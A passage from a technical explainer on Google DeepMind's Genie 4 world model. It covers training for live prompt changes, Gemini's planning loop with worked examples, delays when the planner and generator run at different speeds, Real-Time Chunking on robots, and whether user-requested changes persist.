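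They also had 26 participants compare pairs of videos, and they cite the resulting 1,248 judgements as further support for LongLive. None of these tests involved someone steering the view while the prompts changed, as Genie 4 users do.

### Training a model to accept a change of prompt

A generator trained only on short clips with one description each has no training examples in which the text changes partway through a video. Recomputing the cache helps, but LongLive also includes prompt changes in training.

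They needed no new videos for this. They took prompts from VidProM, a collection of real requests to video generators, and had a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, write a follow-up to each. Every follow-up had to be a complete paragraph of 80 to 100 words describing the next moment of the same shot. It had to add exactly one new action or object for the existing main subject and keep the setting, mood, style and camera the same. It also could not use words such as "still" and "continues", which only make sense to someone who has read the earlier prompt.

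The training used a larger version of Wan2.1, with 14 billion parameters, as a "teacher". The smaller model, the "student", generated video, and training made its clips more like those the teacher would produce for the same prompt. The teacher was reliable only for short clips, so the researchers trained on long videos five seconds at a time.

Suppose the prompt changes 25 seconds into a one-minute video. The student generates five clips under the original prompt, each continuing from the one before. It then recomputes its cache under the follow-up prompt and generates seven more clips. The teacher also switches to the follow-up prompt at 25 seconds, because otherwise the training would penalise the student for following the new prompt.

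Throughout training, the student continues from its own imperfect frames, as it will have to in use, so it is also trained to cope with accumulated error. Each training video contained one prompt change, at a random time between 5 and 55 seconds, but the model handled the five changes in each one-minute test. This stage of training took about 12 hours on 64 H100 chips.

With this method, nobody has to film a scene twice with one thing changed. But the student can learn only what the teacher can generate, and the researchers acknowledge that the original model limits the quality of the result. The follow-up prompts also had to keep the setting, mood and camera the same, so they gave the model little or no practice with changes of weather or viewpoint. Training for live prompts like those in Genie 4 would need a wider range of examples.

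A world steered by live text prompts would also need navigation, which other open systems have concentrated on. LongLive, in its survey of the field, describes three of them as tailored to video game settings. The Matrix offers first- and third-person control, Matrix-Game was trained on video labelled with the player's actions, and Yume builds an explorable environment from an image, a video or text. MAGI-1 accepts new prompts in general video, but someone has to adjust its cache settings by hand when the prompt changes.

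These navigation systems mainly handle changes in aₜ, and LongLive mainly handles changes in cₜ. A model like Genie 4 has to handle both at once. If the user turns left while typing "a heron lands on the boat", the model has to link the moving background to the mouse and the bird to the text. Its training examples presumably have to include such combinations. DeepMind has not published how it trained Genie 4 to do this.

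### Why one added person is harder than rain

Adding a person is probably harder to get right than adding rain, even though rain changes more of the picture. LongLive reports no separate scores for the two kinds of change, so this is an inference from how such generators work.

Rain applies to the whole picture, so each patch can change in much the same way, by becoming darker, wetter or more streaked. "A man walks in" should affect only a few patches, and the text doesn't specify which. Together, the patches have to show one man, in one place and at one size. This can go wrong, as in the Genie 4 test video, where a prompt for a single animal produced a row of porcupines.

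Rain can also begin gradually, with the sky darkening a little in each frame so that every new picture stays close to the one before. A man can't be partly present, so he has to come through a door, around a corner or in from the edge of the picture, and the model has to generate an entrance that fits the scene. If no entrance fits, the model has to either make him appear from nowhere or leave him out.

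The prompt also becomes less useful once the man has arrived. The model can keep producing rain as long as the current text mentions it, and nobody will notice that the drops are different. But the words "a man" don't specify his grey coat or his limp. Those details exist only in the frames, so the model has to carry them forward from there. If he is out of view for longer than the model's memory lasts, the text may bring back a different man.

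An error in a small figure is easy to miss in training and testing. A person 60 pixels wide and 150 pixels tall fills about 1% of a 720p frame. If that person had the wrong coat, a score averaged over the whole frame would barely change, but a user would spot the mistake immediately.

A game engine avoids much of this because it keeps an explicit list of objects. With each input, it updates the state of that list, s:

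sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, eₜ)

Here f stands for the engine's rules and eₜ for a requested event. A separate step draws the picture xₜ from sₜ. To add a man, the engine adds one entry to the list, with a position, a coat and a way of walking. It can then count the people in the scene exactly.

Genie has no such list. In Google's interview about world models, a Genie researcher gives the example of a ball that starts to roll when the user bumps into it. The model stores that ball implicitly, in the recent frames and the saved results computed from them.

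With Genie 4's rolling window, taken here as w frames long, the formula becomes:

p(xₜ | xₜ₋w, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ, cₜ)

If the man does not appear in those w frames and the current text prompt doesn't mention him, the model has almost nothing from which to reproduce him. At most, traces of him may remain in the cached history or in some additional memory that DeepMind has not described.

A less reliable memory may still be worth accepting to get an open-ended text box, because a game engine can't add a man unless someone has already built the character.

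## What Gemini does behind the scenes

A generator draws each frame from the current text, but users type very little. A person would understand "He makes it vanish", but the prompt leaves out what vanishes, how, and what has to happen first. In Genie 4, Gemini models work out these details. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi list "steering powered by Gemini models" among the features in their launch post's summary.

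Gemini is a family of models, though, and its members do at least six different jobs in and around Genie worlds:

| Role | Input | Output | Who decides that something happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni | not published | realistic appearance and behaviour | nobody; Omni affects how events look, not which ones occur |
| Planner, reportedly Gemini 3.8 Flash | the live prompt and, in press accounts, the current frames | a plan of events | the user makes the request, and the planner fills in the steps |
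| Gemini 4 Argon, in a robotics experiment | a task | steps in the form of text captions | whoever sets the task, with Argon choosing the steps |
| Companion in Project Genie | the running session | suggestions of where to go, and events | the user for movement, Gemini for the events it triggers |
| Creation agent in Project Genie | a conversation with the user | a world to explore | the user, before the session starts |
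| SIMA 2 | a view of the world and a goal | the actions of one character | SIMA 2, for its own character only |

The version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Google sells can't produce Genie 4's pictures or sound. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, it accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files but outputs only text. It could therefore read Genie 4's frames and write instructions about them. Coverage of the launch often fails to separate these jobs. For example, gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) describes Genie 4 as having a new underlying engine powered by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which sounds as if Flash draws the pictures.

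### Gemini Omni and the look of the world

Google DeepMind says on its product page that Gemini Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". Omni can generate video by itself, and Google's robotics developers call it a video world model. But DeepMind doesn't explain on that page what "anchors" means in practice, or whether Omni does anything during a session.

DeepMind could have built Genie 4 by training a copy of Omni further for speed and navigation. Omni could also have been the teacher for a smaller, faster model, as the large version of Wan2.1 was for LongLive. In both cases, Omni itself would be used only in training, before the user typed anything. A third possibility is that Omni runs at the start of each session, for example to turn the world description into an opening picture.

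DeepMind's statement that Genie 4 "incorporates and builds on capabilities from the Gemini family" fits the first two arrangements slightly better. So does the limit of 42 milliseconds per frame, which leaves little time to run a second large model. In any of these arrangements, Omni would influence what a peacock looks like and how its tail moves, but would not determine whether the peacock vanishes.

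### The planning loop

The planner makes that kind of decision, but DeepMind describes it only briefly. According to the product page, Gemini interprets prompts and makes "dynamic plans within changing worlds". DeepMind doesn't specify there which Gemini model it uses.

The model's name and most of the detail come from press accounts. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guide that follows the pictures as Genie 4 produces them, works out what should happen next and then checks whether each step has happened. Popular AI, a newsletter, attributes this to Google and links to the launch post, so it may follow DeepMind's own wording closely. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, gives a similar account in *拉爆游戏引擎？*, in which reporter Zheng Jiamei writes that Flash observes the picture, splits up the task and adjusts the plan as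 the task progresses.

Together, these accounts describe a loop of six steps:

| Step | What DeepMind states on its product page | What press accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the instruction | Gemini interprets prompts | – |
| 2. Look at the current picture | – | Flash watches the frames |
| 3. Break the request into steps | Gemini makes plans | Flash splits the task |
| 4. Pass the steps to Genie 4 | Argon does so, as text captions | – |
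| 5. Check the result | – | Flash checks whether each step is complete |
| 6. Revise the plan | the plans are "dynamic" | Flash adjusts the plan as events unfold |

The fourth step is uncertain because DeepMind mentions text captions only in connection with Argon and the robotics experiment. Flash would naturally send its steps in the same form, since it can only produce text, but DeepMind doesn't say so on the page.

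The planner has to check and revise because Genie 4 generates its frames partly at random. If a caption describes a door opening, the door may open, jam halfway or turn into a window. Without checking the result, the planner would go on to have somebody walk through the door even if it hadn't opened. The user can also disrupt a plan partway through by walking off or typing something else.

This kind of check is hard because a picture doesn't show everything. Leiphone gives the example of a robot arm that lowers a pipette to a small well in a laboratory plate, releases liquid and rises again. A frame with the pipette above the right well shows only that the position is right. If the arm rises without releasing any liquid, the movements look complete although the task has failed. Zheng suggests that a planner could label each event as in progress, complete, failed or awaiting confirmation,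 and check again before moving on when the evidence is weak. DeepMind has not disclosed whether Flash does anything like this.

The planner may also help keep the world consistent. DeepMind credits the Gemini models other than Omni with the reasoning "needed to help maintain a simulation's coherence and continuity". It isn't obvious how a model that writes text could help with this, since Genie 4 generates the pictures. The planner could plausibly keep a written record of details that are about to drop out of Genie 4's rolling window. If a man in a grey coat has been out of view for longer than the window lasts, a caption that mentions "the man in the grey coat" gives Genie 4 a description to rebuild him from. It would restore his coat more reliably than his face, which the caption doesn't describe.

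Leiphone proposes a memory along these lines, in which recent frames would preserve poses and appearances, and a compact written log would record which objects exist, what has happened to them, when, and with what result. A log of a two-minute session would fit easily within Flash's input limit, which Google gives as 1,048,576 tokens. But the log and the picture could disagree. In Zheng's example, the log lists a door as closed but a new frame shows it open, and the system would have to work out whether somebody opened the door or the generator drifted.

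### A worked example: the magician and the peacock

One of Google DeepMind's sample worlds shows why a short prompt may need a plan. A magician stands beside a tall wooden table. On the table, a live peacock stands calmly in a large wooden box with no lid. The scene should look like an expensive, understated television drama, with no theatre, stage or fantasy. The page gives no live prompt for this world, but a user might type "he makes it vanish".

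The planner first has to work out what the pronouns refer to. "He" can only be the magician, the one person in the description. "It" could be the peacock, the box or even the table. Nothing in the sentence settles which, but anyone who knows about magic shows will choose the peacock.

The next step is to choose a method. A magician would normally close the lid, but this box has none. A flash of light or a puff of smoke would work quickly, but it would clash with a description that excludes fantasy. A cloth suits the scene better, but the description doesn't mention one, so the magician has to produce it from somewhere.

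The plan below is illustrative. It doesn't come from DeepMind or from a real session.

1. The magician takes a folded dark cloth from his jacket and shakes it open.
2. He spreads the cloth over the box until it hides the peacock completely.
3. He rests a hand on the cloth, and it sinks until it lies flat across the top of the box.
4. He pulls the cloth away in one movement.
5. The inside of the box is empty, and the peacock is nowhere in the room.

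The prompt contains none of these steps except, in a sense, the last. Their order also matters. If the peacock disappears during step 1, the user sees a bird vanish while a man unfolds a cloth, which satisfies the words of the prompt but isn't a magic trick. If step 4 comes before step 3, the cloth comes off and the bird is still there.

Covering the peacock may help the generator as well as the audience. If a full box suddenly became empty, the new frame would contradict the ones just before it, even if it matched the text. After a few seconds of frames that show only cloth, an empty box no longer contradicts the most recent frames. This is an inference from how such generators generally work, and a model with a long enough memory might still bring back the peacock when the cloth comes off.

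The planner can check some of these steps better than others. After step 2, it can check for a tail sticking out from under the cloth and, if there is one, have the magician tug the cloth down before he goes on. After step 3, it can't check whether the bird has gone until step 4, when the user sees the result too. If the peacock is still there, the planner can't regenerate the last few seconds, so the plan has to continue from the failure, perhaps with the magician looking puzzled and trying again.

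In this example, the user asked only for something to vanish, and the planner added the cloth, which the user might not want. A user who cares about the method can specify it, for instance by typing "he covers the box with a red cloth" and waiting for the result before asking for the next step. For "it starts to rain", one caption would probably be enough, and an elaborate plan would only add things the user didn't request.

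### A planning loop with published instructions

Google has published part of the instructions for a similar loop, which steers Gemini Omni rather than Genie 4. Rao (2026) describes the loop in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, a post for developers from 13 October, two weeks before Genie 4 launched. DeepMind also used Gemini 4 Argon in its robotics experiment with Genie 4.

In this demonstration, Argon directs robot hands in a video that Omni generates. The hands have to push five scattered Scrabble tiles into a neat row that spells ARGON. Argon receives the goal and some frames from the latest stretch of video, then writes a prompt for the next stretch. Omni generates that stretch, and Argon inspects the new frames and refines its prompts. The finished video took 33 steps.

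The instructions to Argon contain four practical rules:

- Break a complex motion into simple actions, one at a time and each in a single direction.
- Keep a hand that isn't working out of the way, so that it doesn't hide the objects from the camera.
- State which parts of the table become empty after an object has moved.
- Give each action a timestamp.

Rao doesn't explain these rules, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. A push to the left is easier to generate and check than "arrange the tiles". Argon can judge the result only from the frames, and a hand in front of a tile would block the view.

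The rule about empty areas is the most informative. A person asked to move a tile from left to right doesn't need to be told that the left side will then be empty, but a video generator may leave a copy of the tile there because the earlier frames show one. The rule suggests that Google's developers met this problem and found that stating the obvious helped. Step 5 of the peacock plan applies the same idea by stating that the box is empty.

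Argon has less information in the Scrabble task than in another of the post's demonstrations, where it controls a real robot arm that sets a fallen mug upright and puts a crumpled napkin inside. With the arm, Argon gets a camera picture, and the arm's software also reports the gripper's position, whether it is holding something and whether a grasp has failed. Argon gets only frames from the Scrabble prompt, so no sensor can confirm that a generated hand is holding a tile when it seems to be.

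This loop is the closest published example of what the press accounts describe for Genie 4, but it works under easier conditions. Omni produces video in segments, and Argon can analyze each one before writing the next prompt. A Genie 4 world keeps running while Gemini works, and the user can still walk around in it.

### The robotics experiment with Gemini 4 Argon

DeepMind combined Argon with Genie 4 in an experiment that it presents as an early exploration of uses in robotics. According to the product page, Argon "creates a detailed multi-step plan to complete a task", and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while the simulation renders.

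The text beside the experiment doesn't name a robot or a task, but the press accounts do. Leiphone identifies the robot as Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, and Popular AI writes that it plays checkers. Leiphone's word for the game, 跳棋, can mean either checkers or Chinese checkers. A plan for checkers has to include removing any opposing piece the player jumps, whereas in Chinese checkers every piece stays on the board.

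Leiphone calls the method "Interleaved Text Captions", meaning that pieces of text arrive between the frames. New instructions can keep arriving during the game and change what happens next. DeepMind has not disclosed how the captions enter the network.

Leiphone's description of a single move shows how Argon and Genie 4 divide the work. Suppose Apollo has picked up a piece, and the next caption has it place the piece on a particular spot. The arm and the piece must then move while the other pieces stay still, and the movement must continue from the existing grip, so that the piece doesn't slip out of the hand or jump to a new position between the fingers. Argon determines which piece goes where, and Genie 4 has to generate everything in between, including how the fingers open.

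TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 was "not aware of the agent's goal" in DeepMind's earlier test with the SIMA agent. In the Argon experiment, however, the generator receives the plan in words. A caption such as "the robot places the piece on the next square" describes both the attempt and its success. Nothing in DeepMind's description suggests that Argon sends commands to the robot's individual joints, so the experiment shows a generated robot acting out a written plan. Whether success in such a simulation means anything for a real robot is a separate question.

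DeepMind's other robot example uses a UR5, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. The prompt describes the arm holding a pipette and dispensing liquid into a lab plate, which triggers tiny electric sparks. Google DeepMind lists this example with the magician under "Direct complex events", not under the robotics experiment, although reports on Genie 4 tend to discuss it together with Apollo. Under that heading, DeepMind credits Gemini in general with interpreting prompts and planning, so there is no particular reason to think that Argon planned this scene. The scene also looks more like a display of cause and effect than a laboratory procedure, since dispensing liquid into a plate doesn't normally cause sparks.

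DeepMind gives no success rate for either example on its product page, such as how many games Apollo finished, how many of its moves were legal, or how often the liquid reached the right well. Rao gives none for the Scrabble task either, only the one completed video. The post does report that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial reasoning, ahead of every other leading model. That is good evidence that Argon can reason about a scene like the checkerboard, but the test doesn't measure how often Genie 4 carries out what Argon writes.

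### Gemini as a helper or a player

Gemini has two further jobs in Project Genie. One is to act as the creation agent, which builds a world with the user through conversation. The user can reject the agent's proposals before anything happens in the world, and its work ends when exploration begins.

During a session, Gemini can reportedly also act as a companion that watches what the user is doing, suggests where to go next and triggers events. The user can ignore its suggestions, but it can start an event such as a storm without a live prompt from the user.

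This makes surprises harder to explain. Suppose a heron lands on the rowboat, but the user never mentioned one. The companion may have triggered it, or the planner may have added it while working out another request. Genie 4 may also have produced it unprompted, because herons are common in pictures of ponds. The user sees the same bird in all three cases. It would make sense to test without the companion when judging how well Genie 4 follows instructions.

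Google DeepMind (2025) introduced SIMA 2 as an agent that brings Gemini's reasoning into 3D environments, where it perceives the scene and acts. DeepMind trained it on videos of people playing, with descriptions written partly by people and partly by Gemini. It can tell the user what it intends to do and which steps it will take. Those steps look much like the planner's, but they cover only what SIMA 2's own character does, so it can look for shelter from rain but can't start the rain as the planner can.

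### Agent designs older than language models

Pairing a model that predicts with a model that decides has a long history. The Decoder's headline on the launch described Genie 4 as a modern spin on "agent designs that predate LLMs" (large language models). A summary of the article, gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), takes this to mean the world models of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers in that field have worked for decades on agents with an internal model of their surroundings. This may be the summary's own interpretation, and The Decoder may have meant a narrower design.

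One well-known example is *World Models* (2018) by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge recommends as background to Genie 3. The agent had three parts. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, another predicted which numbers would come next, and a small controller chose the actions. In one experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the predicted version of a video game, and it then worked in the game itself.

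Genie 4 has a similar division of labour. gen-ai.news describes a broader trend of combining fast generators with slower reasoning models to offset each other's weaknesses. But Gemini has much more power over the world than Ha and Schmidhuber's controller. The controller could choose only its own moves, and the world model predicted their results. Gemini can prompt for any event that fits into a sentence, including a landslide that no character caused.

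The purpose is also different. An agent can use a world model to rehearse a move and discard it if the predicted outcome is bad. For a Genie 4 user, the generated world is the finished product. The accounts of the planning loop don't mention a rehearsal, so the user apparently sees the first attempt, including any mistakes.

### How much the planner helps

gen-ai.news credits the planner with keeping the simulation from drifting or contradicting itself. DeepMind's own wording is more modest, since it writes only that Gemini's reasoning helps to maintain coherence. The product page contains no comparison of Genie 4 with and without the planner that would show how large the effect is.

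The demonstrations can't show how much the planning contributes. If the peacock vanishes convincingly, the plan may be the reason, but Genie 4 may also have learned from videos of magic tricks that a cloth comes before an empty box. To tell these apart, a tester would have to run the same opening image and live prompt many times under three conditions. Genie 4 would receive only the user's words in the first and a fixed list of captions written in advance in the second. In the third, the full planner would watch the frames and revise its steps. The tester would count how often the events happened in the right order and how often something changed that nobody had asked for. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much a good plan helps, and comparing the last two would show how much checking adds.

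The planner doesn't solve every problem. DeepMind warns that details drift after several complex edits, and this warning applies to the version of Genie 4 that users receive, which presumably already uses Gemini.

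## How the world can continue while Gemini reasons

A reasoning model may need a second or more to analyze a picture and write the next instruction, but Genie 4 has to deliver a new frame about every 42 milliseconds. If Genie 4 waited for each instruction, the picture would freeze, the sound would stop, and key presses would do nothing.

### Two models at different speeds

The usual solution is to run both models at the same time. The generator keeps producing frames under the last instruction it received, and the planner sends a new one when it is ready. In Leiphone, Zheng suggests this arrangement for Genie 4, borrowing it from hierarchical control, in which a slow upper level sets goals and a fast lower level carries them out. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes recent robot designs that already work this way, with a large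 model planning at a low frequency and a small, fast one producing the movements.

Google DeepMind has not published its scheduling method or the planner's delay. The only clue is its statement that Argon's captions in the robotics experiment reach Genie 4 "as the simulation is rendering". This suggests that Genie 4 doesn't stop for each step, but the statement doesn't show what happens on screen while Argon is still writing.

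The effect of a delay is easy to work out. If the planner takes δ seconds and each frame lasts Δt seconds, the number of frames that pass in the meantime is

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In robotics, δ normally covers network transmission as well as the model's computing time, as in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). For a delay of 1.5 seconds at 24 frames per second, d is 36. A text caption that takes effect at frame t can therefore reflect only the frames up to t − 36.

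The caption then stays in use until the next one arrives. If the planner starts on the next caption immediately, it takes another 36 frames, so the caption in use is always based on frames that are between 1.5 and 3 seconds old. If the user knocks over a vase just after the planner has taken its frames, the captions may not mention it for almost three seconds, and Genie 4 has to generate the fall and the broken pieces without guidance from them.

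Continuing under the last instruction can also go wrong once that instruction has been carried out. If the magician finishes spreading a cloth over the box before the next caption arrives, the generator has no text for what comes next, so he may stand still or spread a second cloth. The planner could reduce this risk by including in the caption what he does afterwards, such as keeping his hand on the cloth.

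### A motorcycle approaching a red light

An instruction that suited the picture it was based on can be wrong by the time it arrives. In Leiphone's example, a virtual motorcycle is approaching a junction when Gemini notices a red light and tells it to slow down. The article gives no numbers, so the calculation below assumes a speed of 50 km/h and a planner delay of 1.5 seconds, which is not a measured value for Genie 4.

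- Speed: 50,000 metres ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 13.9 metres per second
- Distance travelled during the delay: 13.9 × 1.5 ≈ 21 metres
- Frames generated during the delay: 24 × 1.5 = 36

If the planner's picture showed the motorcycle 20 metres from the stop line, the motorcycle has just crossed the line when "slow down" arrives. Following the instruction would stop it in the middle of the junction, which is probably worse than ignoring the instruction.

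The motorcycle also needs v²/2a ≈ 19 metres to stop, assuming it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. Without any delay, an instruction would work from 19 metres away, but with the delay the planner has to detect the light from at least 40 metres. A user walking at 5 km/h covers only about two metres in the same 1.5 seconds, so a late instruction will often do no harm.

By the time the planner's instruction arrives, the motorcycle may have moved, the light may have turned green, and the user may have braked or taken a side street. The instruction won't reflect these changes unless another part of the system checks it against the current scene.

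### Handling late instructions

Leiphone proposes several ways to catch such instructions, though DeepMind has not said whether it uses any of them. One is to label each instruction with the time of the observation it was based on, the event it belongs to, and the conditions under which it applies. Labels are easy to add, but they help only if some part of the system compares them with the current state of the world.

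The simplest comparison is an age limit, such as ignoring every instruction based on a picture more than two seconds old. This requires only a clock. But some instructions stay useful longer than others. "It starts to rain" is just as useful after three seconds as after one, while "slow down" may be useless after 1.5 seconds. Also, if the limit is shorter than the planner's usual delay, every instruction expires and the planner never affects the world.

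A more precise rule would drop the instruction if the motorcycle has already crossed the line. A game engine could check this by comparing two stored positions, but with Genie 4 a model would have to judge from the latest frames, which takes time and can go wrong. Dropping an instruction also leaves a gap, because the planner needs another 1.5 seconds to write a replacement. Sometimes the gap is preferable, such as when a bystander would otherwise shout a warning after the crash.

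Some instructions arrive in time but in the middle of another action. In Zheng's example, a robot arm has already picked up an object. A new instruction can change where the arm takes it, but the arm must finish or abandon that action before it can grasp something else. The system therefore needs points at which it can interrupt an action. Waiting for such a point adds to the delay, so urgent instructions, such as one for a motorcycle about to run a red light, would also need priority.

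The planner can also write its instruction to fit the moment it will arrive. If the motorcycle is 60 metres from the line, it will be about 39 metres away after 1.5 seconds, and "the motorcycle brakes and stops at the line" will still make sense. This avoids wasted instructions, but it relies on guesses about what the user will do and how long the planner will take. If the planner takes 2.5 seconds, the motorcycle will be 14 metres further on than expected.

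For the same reason, the planner could send several steps in advance, so Genie 4 always has an instruction for the next few seconds. The later steps would be based on information that is more out of date by the time they are carried out. Robot researchers have studied this trade-off in detail, because a robot's surroundings don't pause while its model computes.

### Real-Time Chunking on robots

Black and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and at UC Berkeley, tested their method on robots controlled by a model called π0.5. The model takes camera pictures and an instruction and produces a "chunk" of 50 small actions. Each action lasts 20 milliseconds, so a chunk covers one second of movement.

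Many earlier systems carry out part of a chunk and then stop while the model computes the next one. These pauses slow the robot and produce motion unlike anything in its training. Computing the next chunk while the robot moves avoids the pauses, but the two chunks may not fit together. For example, the old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching abruptly makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two paths may steer it into the obstacle.

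Real-Time Chunking, the method that Black and colleagues developed, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

1. While the robot is moving, the system estimates how long the next computation will take. To be safe, it uses the longest of its recent delays.
2. It "freezes" the actions that the robot will carry out during that time, since they can no longer change.
3. The model fills in the rest of the new chunk, using the latest camera picture and keeping it consistent with the frozen part. The researchers compare this to inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture.
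4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The old chunk also influences actions that are not frozen, but less and less the further ahead they lie. If H is the number of actions in a chunk, s the number that the robot carries out before switching, and d the delay in actions, then action i of the new chunk follows the old one with this weight:

- Wᵢ = 1 for i < d
- Wᵢ = cᵢ × (exp(cᵢ) − 1) / (e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where cᵢ = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)
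- Wᵢ = 0 for i ≥ H − s

In a chunk of 16 actions with d = 4 and s = 5, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weight is 0.71 for the fifth action (number 4, counting from zero) and falls to 0.01 by the eleventh. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model can choose them freely.

The method requires s to be at least d and at most H − d, so a chunk must cover at least twice the delay. By the same rule, a Genie 4 planner with a 1.5-second delay would have to plan at least three seconds ahead.

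Black and colleagues first tested Real-Time Chunking in simulation, on 12 tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. They added random errors to the actions, so a robot couldn't succeed by following a fixed plan. Real-Time Chunking handled delays best, and its lead over Bidirectional Decoding, a competing method that needs much more computation, grew as the delays got longer. Averaging did badly even without any delay.

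They then gave two-armed robots six real tasks, including folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. The tests included 480 attempts and took 28 hours of robot time. The researchers ran them with the system's normal delay and with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant server. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken.

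Real-Time Chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, although its lead was statistically significant only with the extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. Its throughput didn't fall as the delay grew, whereas robots that stopped to wait became steadily slower. Two methods based on averaging failed completely with the extra delay, because the arms shook so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-Time Chunking was faster than waiting even with the pauses subtracted, apparently because the robots made fewer mistakes and retried less. It needed more computation, taking 97 milliseconds per chunk compared with 76.

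This is strong evidence that a system can act during a delay without losing performance, but the conditions differ from those in Genie 4. The longest delay in the robot tests was about a third of a second, and the motorcycle example assumes nearly five times that. The frozen actions are also exact commands to the robot, while a text caption leaves most of the movement to Genie 4. The planner can assume that "he spreads the cloth over the box" will run before its next caption arrives and plan from there, but it can't predict exactly where the cloth will lie.

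*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) later moved part of the method into training, where the model learns to continue from actions that are already fixed. At run time, the model then needs only the fixed actions, not the whole overlap with the old chunk.

A successor, *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026), applies the idea to models that generate actions autoregressively, as Genie 4 does with frames. It defines real-time execution narrowly, as having an action available at every time step. The definition doesn't require the actions to be smooth or to respond quickly to changes, and an uninterrupted stream of actions doesn't guarantee that the robot succeeds. Similarly, a Genie 4 world that runs at a steady 24 frames per second may still be following an outdated caption.

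### How long users wait

Users may notice three different delays, depending on what they ask for. The published figures cover two of them:

| Request | Reported delay | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Key press | 0.2–0.5 seconds | send the signal to the server, generate frames and send them back |
| Simple live prompt | 1–2 seconds | also interpret the text and pass it to the generator |
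| Planned event | none published | also work out the steps and show them in order |

凤凰网 reported both figures for fast connections, but it is unclear whether they measure the delay until the first visible change or until the finished result. With rain, the first drops could easily appear several seconds before the street looks wet.

Even the shortest delay, the one after a key press, includes a round trip over the network. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Genie researcher Jack Parker-Holder says a key press in Genie 3 travels to a cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and returns as a finished frame, a process he calls "technically very demanding". When Project Genie opened with Genie 3, Google warned that characters could sometimes be slow to respond to the controls.

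A typed change takes roughly 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer than a key press. That extra time may include a call to Gemini, but there are no public measurements of the planner. Developers have timed older Flash models through Google's public API. A team building a voice assistant reports in *High TTFT (~2s) with Gemini Flash vs ~150ms on Groq*, a post on Google's developer forum, that a preview of Gemini 3 Flash took about 2.2 seconds to begin its answer in March 2026, while Qwen3-32B, an open model on Groq's service, took 0.16 seconds. A game developer reports in *Increased Latency in the Gemini 2.5 Flash API* that the average response time rose from 1.21 seconds in August to 2.29 seconds in December, even with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

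These measurements make 1.5 seconds a reasonable assumption for the motorcycle example, but they don't show how fast the Genie 4 planner is. The planner reportedly uses a newer model, and Google could run it on reserved hardware close to the generator. If it took 2.2 seconds just to start answering, and every live prompt had to go through it first, the picture couldn't change within the reported one to two seconds. So either the planner is faster than that, or simple prompts such as "it starts to rain" can reach Genie 4 without waiting for the planner.

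It is useful to measure both how long the first step of a planned event takes to appear and how long the last step takes to finish. Suppose the magician's trick has five steps of two seconds each, and the planner spends 1.5 seconds checking each step before it sends the next. The four checks add six seconds, a tenth of a one-minute session, so the trick takes 16 seconds instead of 10, not counting the wait for the first step. The planner could avoid these pauses by sending each caption early, but then the magician might pull away the cloth before the planner had checked that it covered the peacock.

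## Whether a change lasts and the rest of the world stays the same

When a user requests a change with a live prompt, the change has to appear on screen and still be there in the same form after the user looks away and back. The rest of the world has to stay the same, apart from whatever the change would cause.

### A woman in a yellow raincoat

One of DeepMind's sample worlds is a crowded rural Japanese train station in the 1980s. A long, deep-red train stands on the nearest track, and the only railway inspector stands close to the camera in a dark navy uniform. Suppose a user types "a woman in a yellow raincoat walks onto the platform", watches her arrive, turns to face the train for ten seconds, then turns back. The prompt and the results below are illustrative.

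| What the user finds | Change appears | Change persists | Rest stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in a yellow raincoat ever arrives | no | – | yes |
| She arrives but has vanished when the user turns back | yes | no | yes |
| She is still there, but her raincoat is now green | yes | no | yes |
| She is unchanged, but there are now two inspectors | yes | yes | no |

The green raincoat case is the easiest of these failures to overlook, because a tester who checks only whether an added woman is still on the platform will count the run as a success, even though the generator has replaced the original woman with a similar one.

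The description includes passengers who walk, board and wait with luggage, so "the rest stays the same" has to allow for movement. Passengers may go anywhere, but each should remain the same person. Popular AI says of the same scene that if a passenger disappears behind something, another plausible commuter is not an adequate replacement. Most users would never notice the swap in a dense crowd, so a busy scene can look more stable than it is.

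Judging any of these requirements alone can be misleading. A generator that ignored every live prompt would keep the station intact, and one that started a new scene for every prompt would follow the text well. LongLive reports a milder version of this problem. Keeping the old cached history gave a smooth video that followed the new prompt poorly, while discarding it gave a video that followed the prompt better but was less smooth.

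### How small errors grow

Each frame depends on frames that the model generated earlier. If the inspector's navy uniform comes out slightly too light in one frame, the model relies partly on that frame when it colours the uniform in later ones. Inaccuracies can accumulate this way, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter give as the reason that generating an environment frame by frame is generally harder than generating an entire video at once. A whole-clip generator can still adjust the beginning to match the end, but Genie can't, because the user has already seen the beginning.

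A simple model shows how much depends on what happens to an error once it exists. Let eₜ be the error in the uniform's brightness at frame t, ε the new error that each frame adds, and ρ the share of the old error that carries over:

eₜ = ρ × eₜ₋₁ + ε

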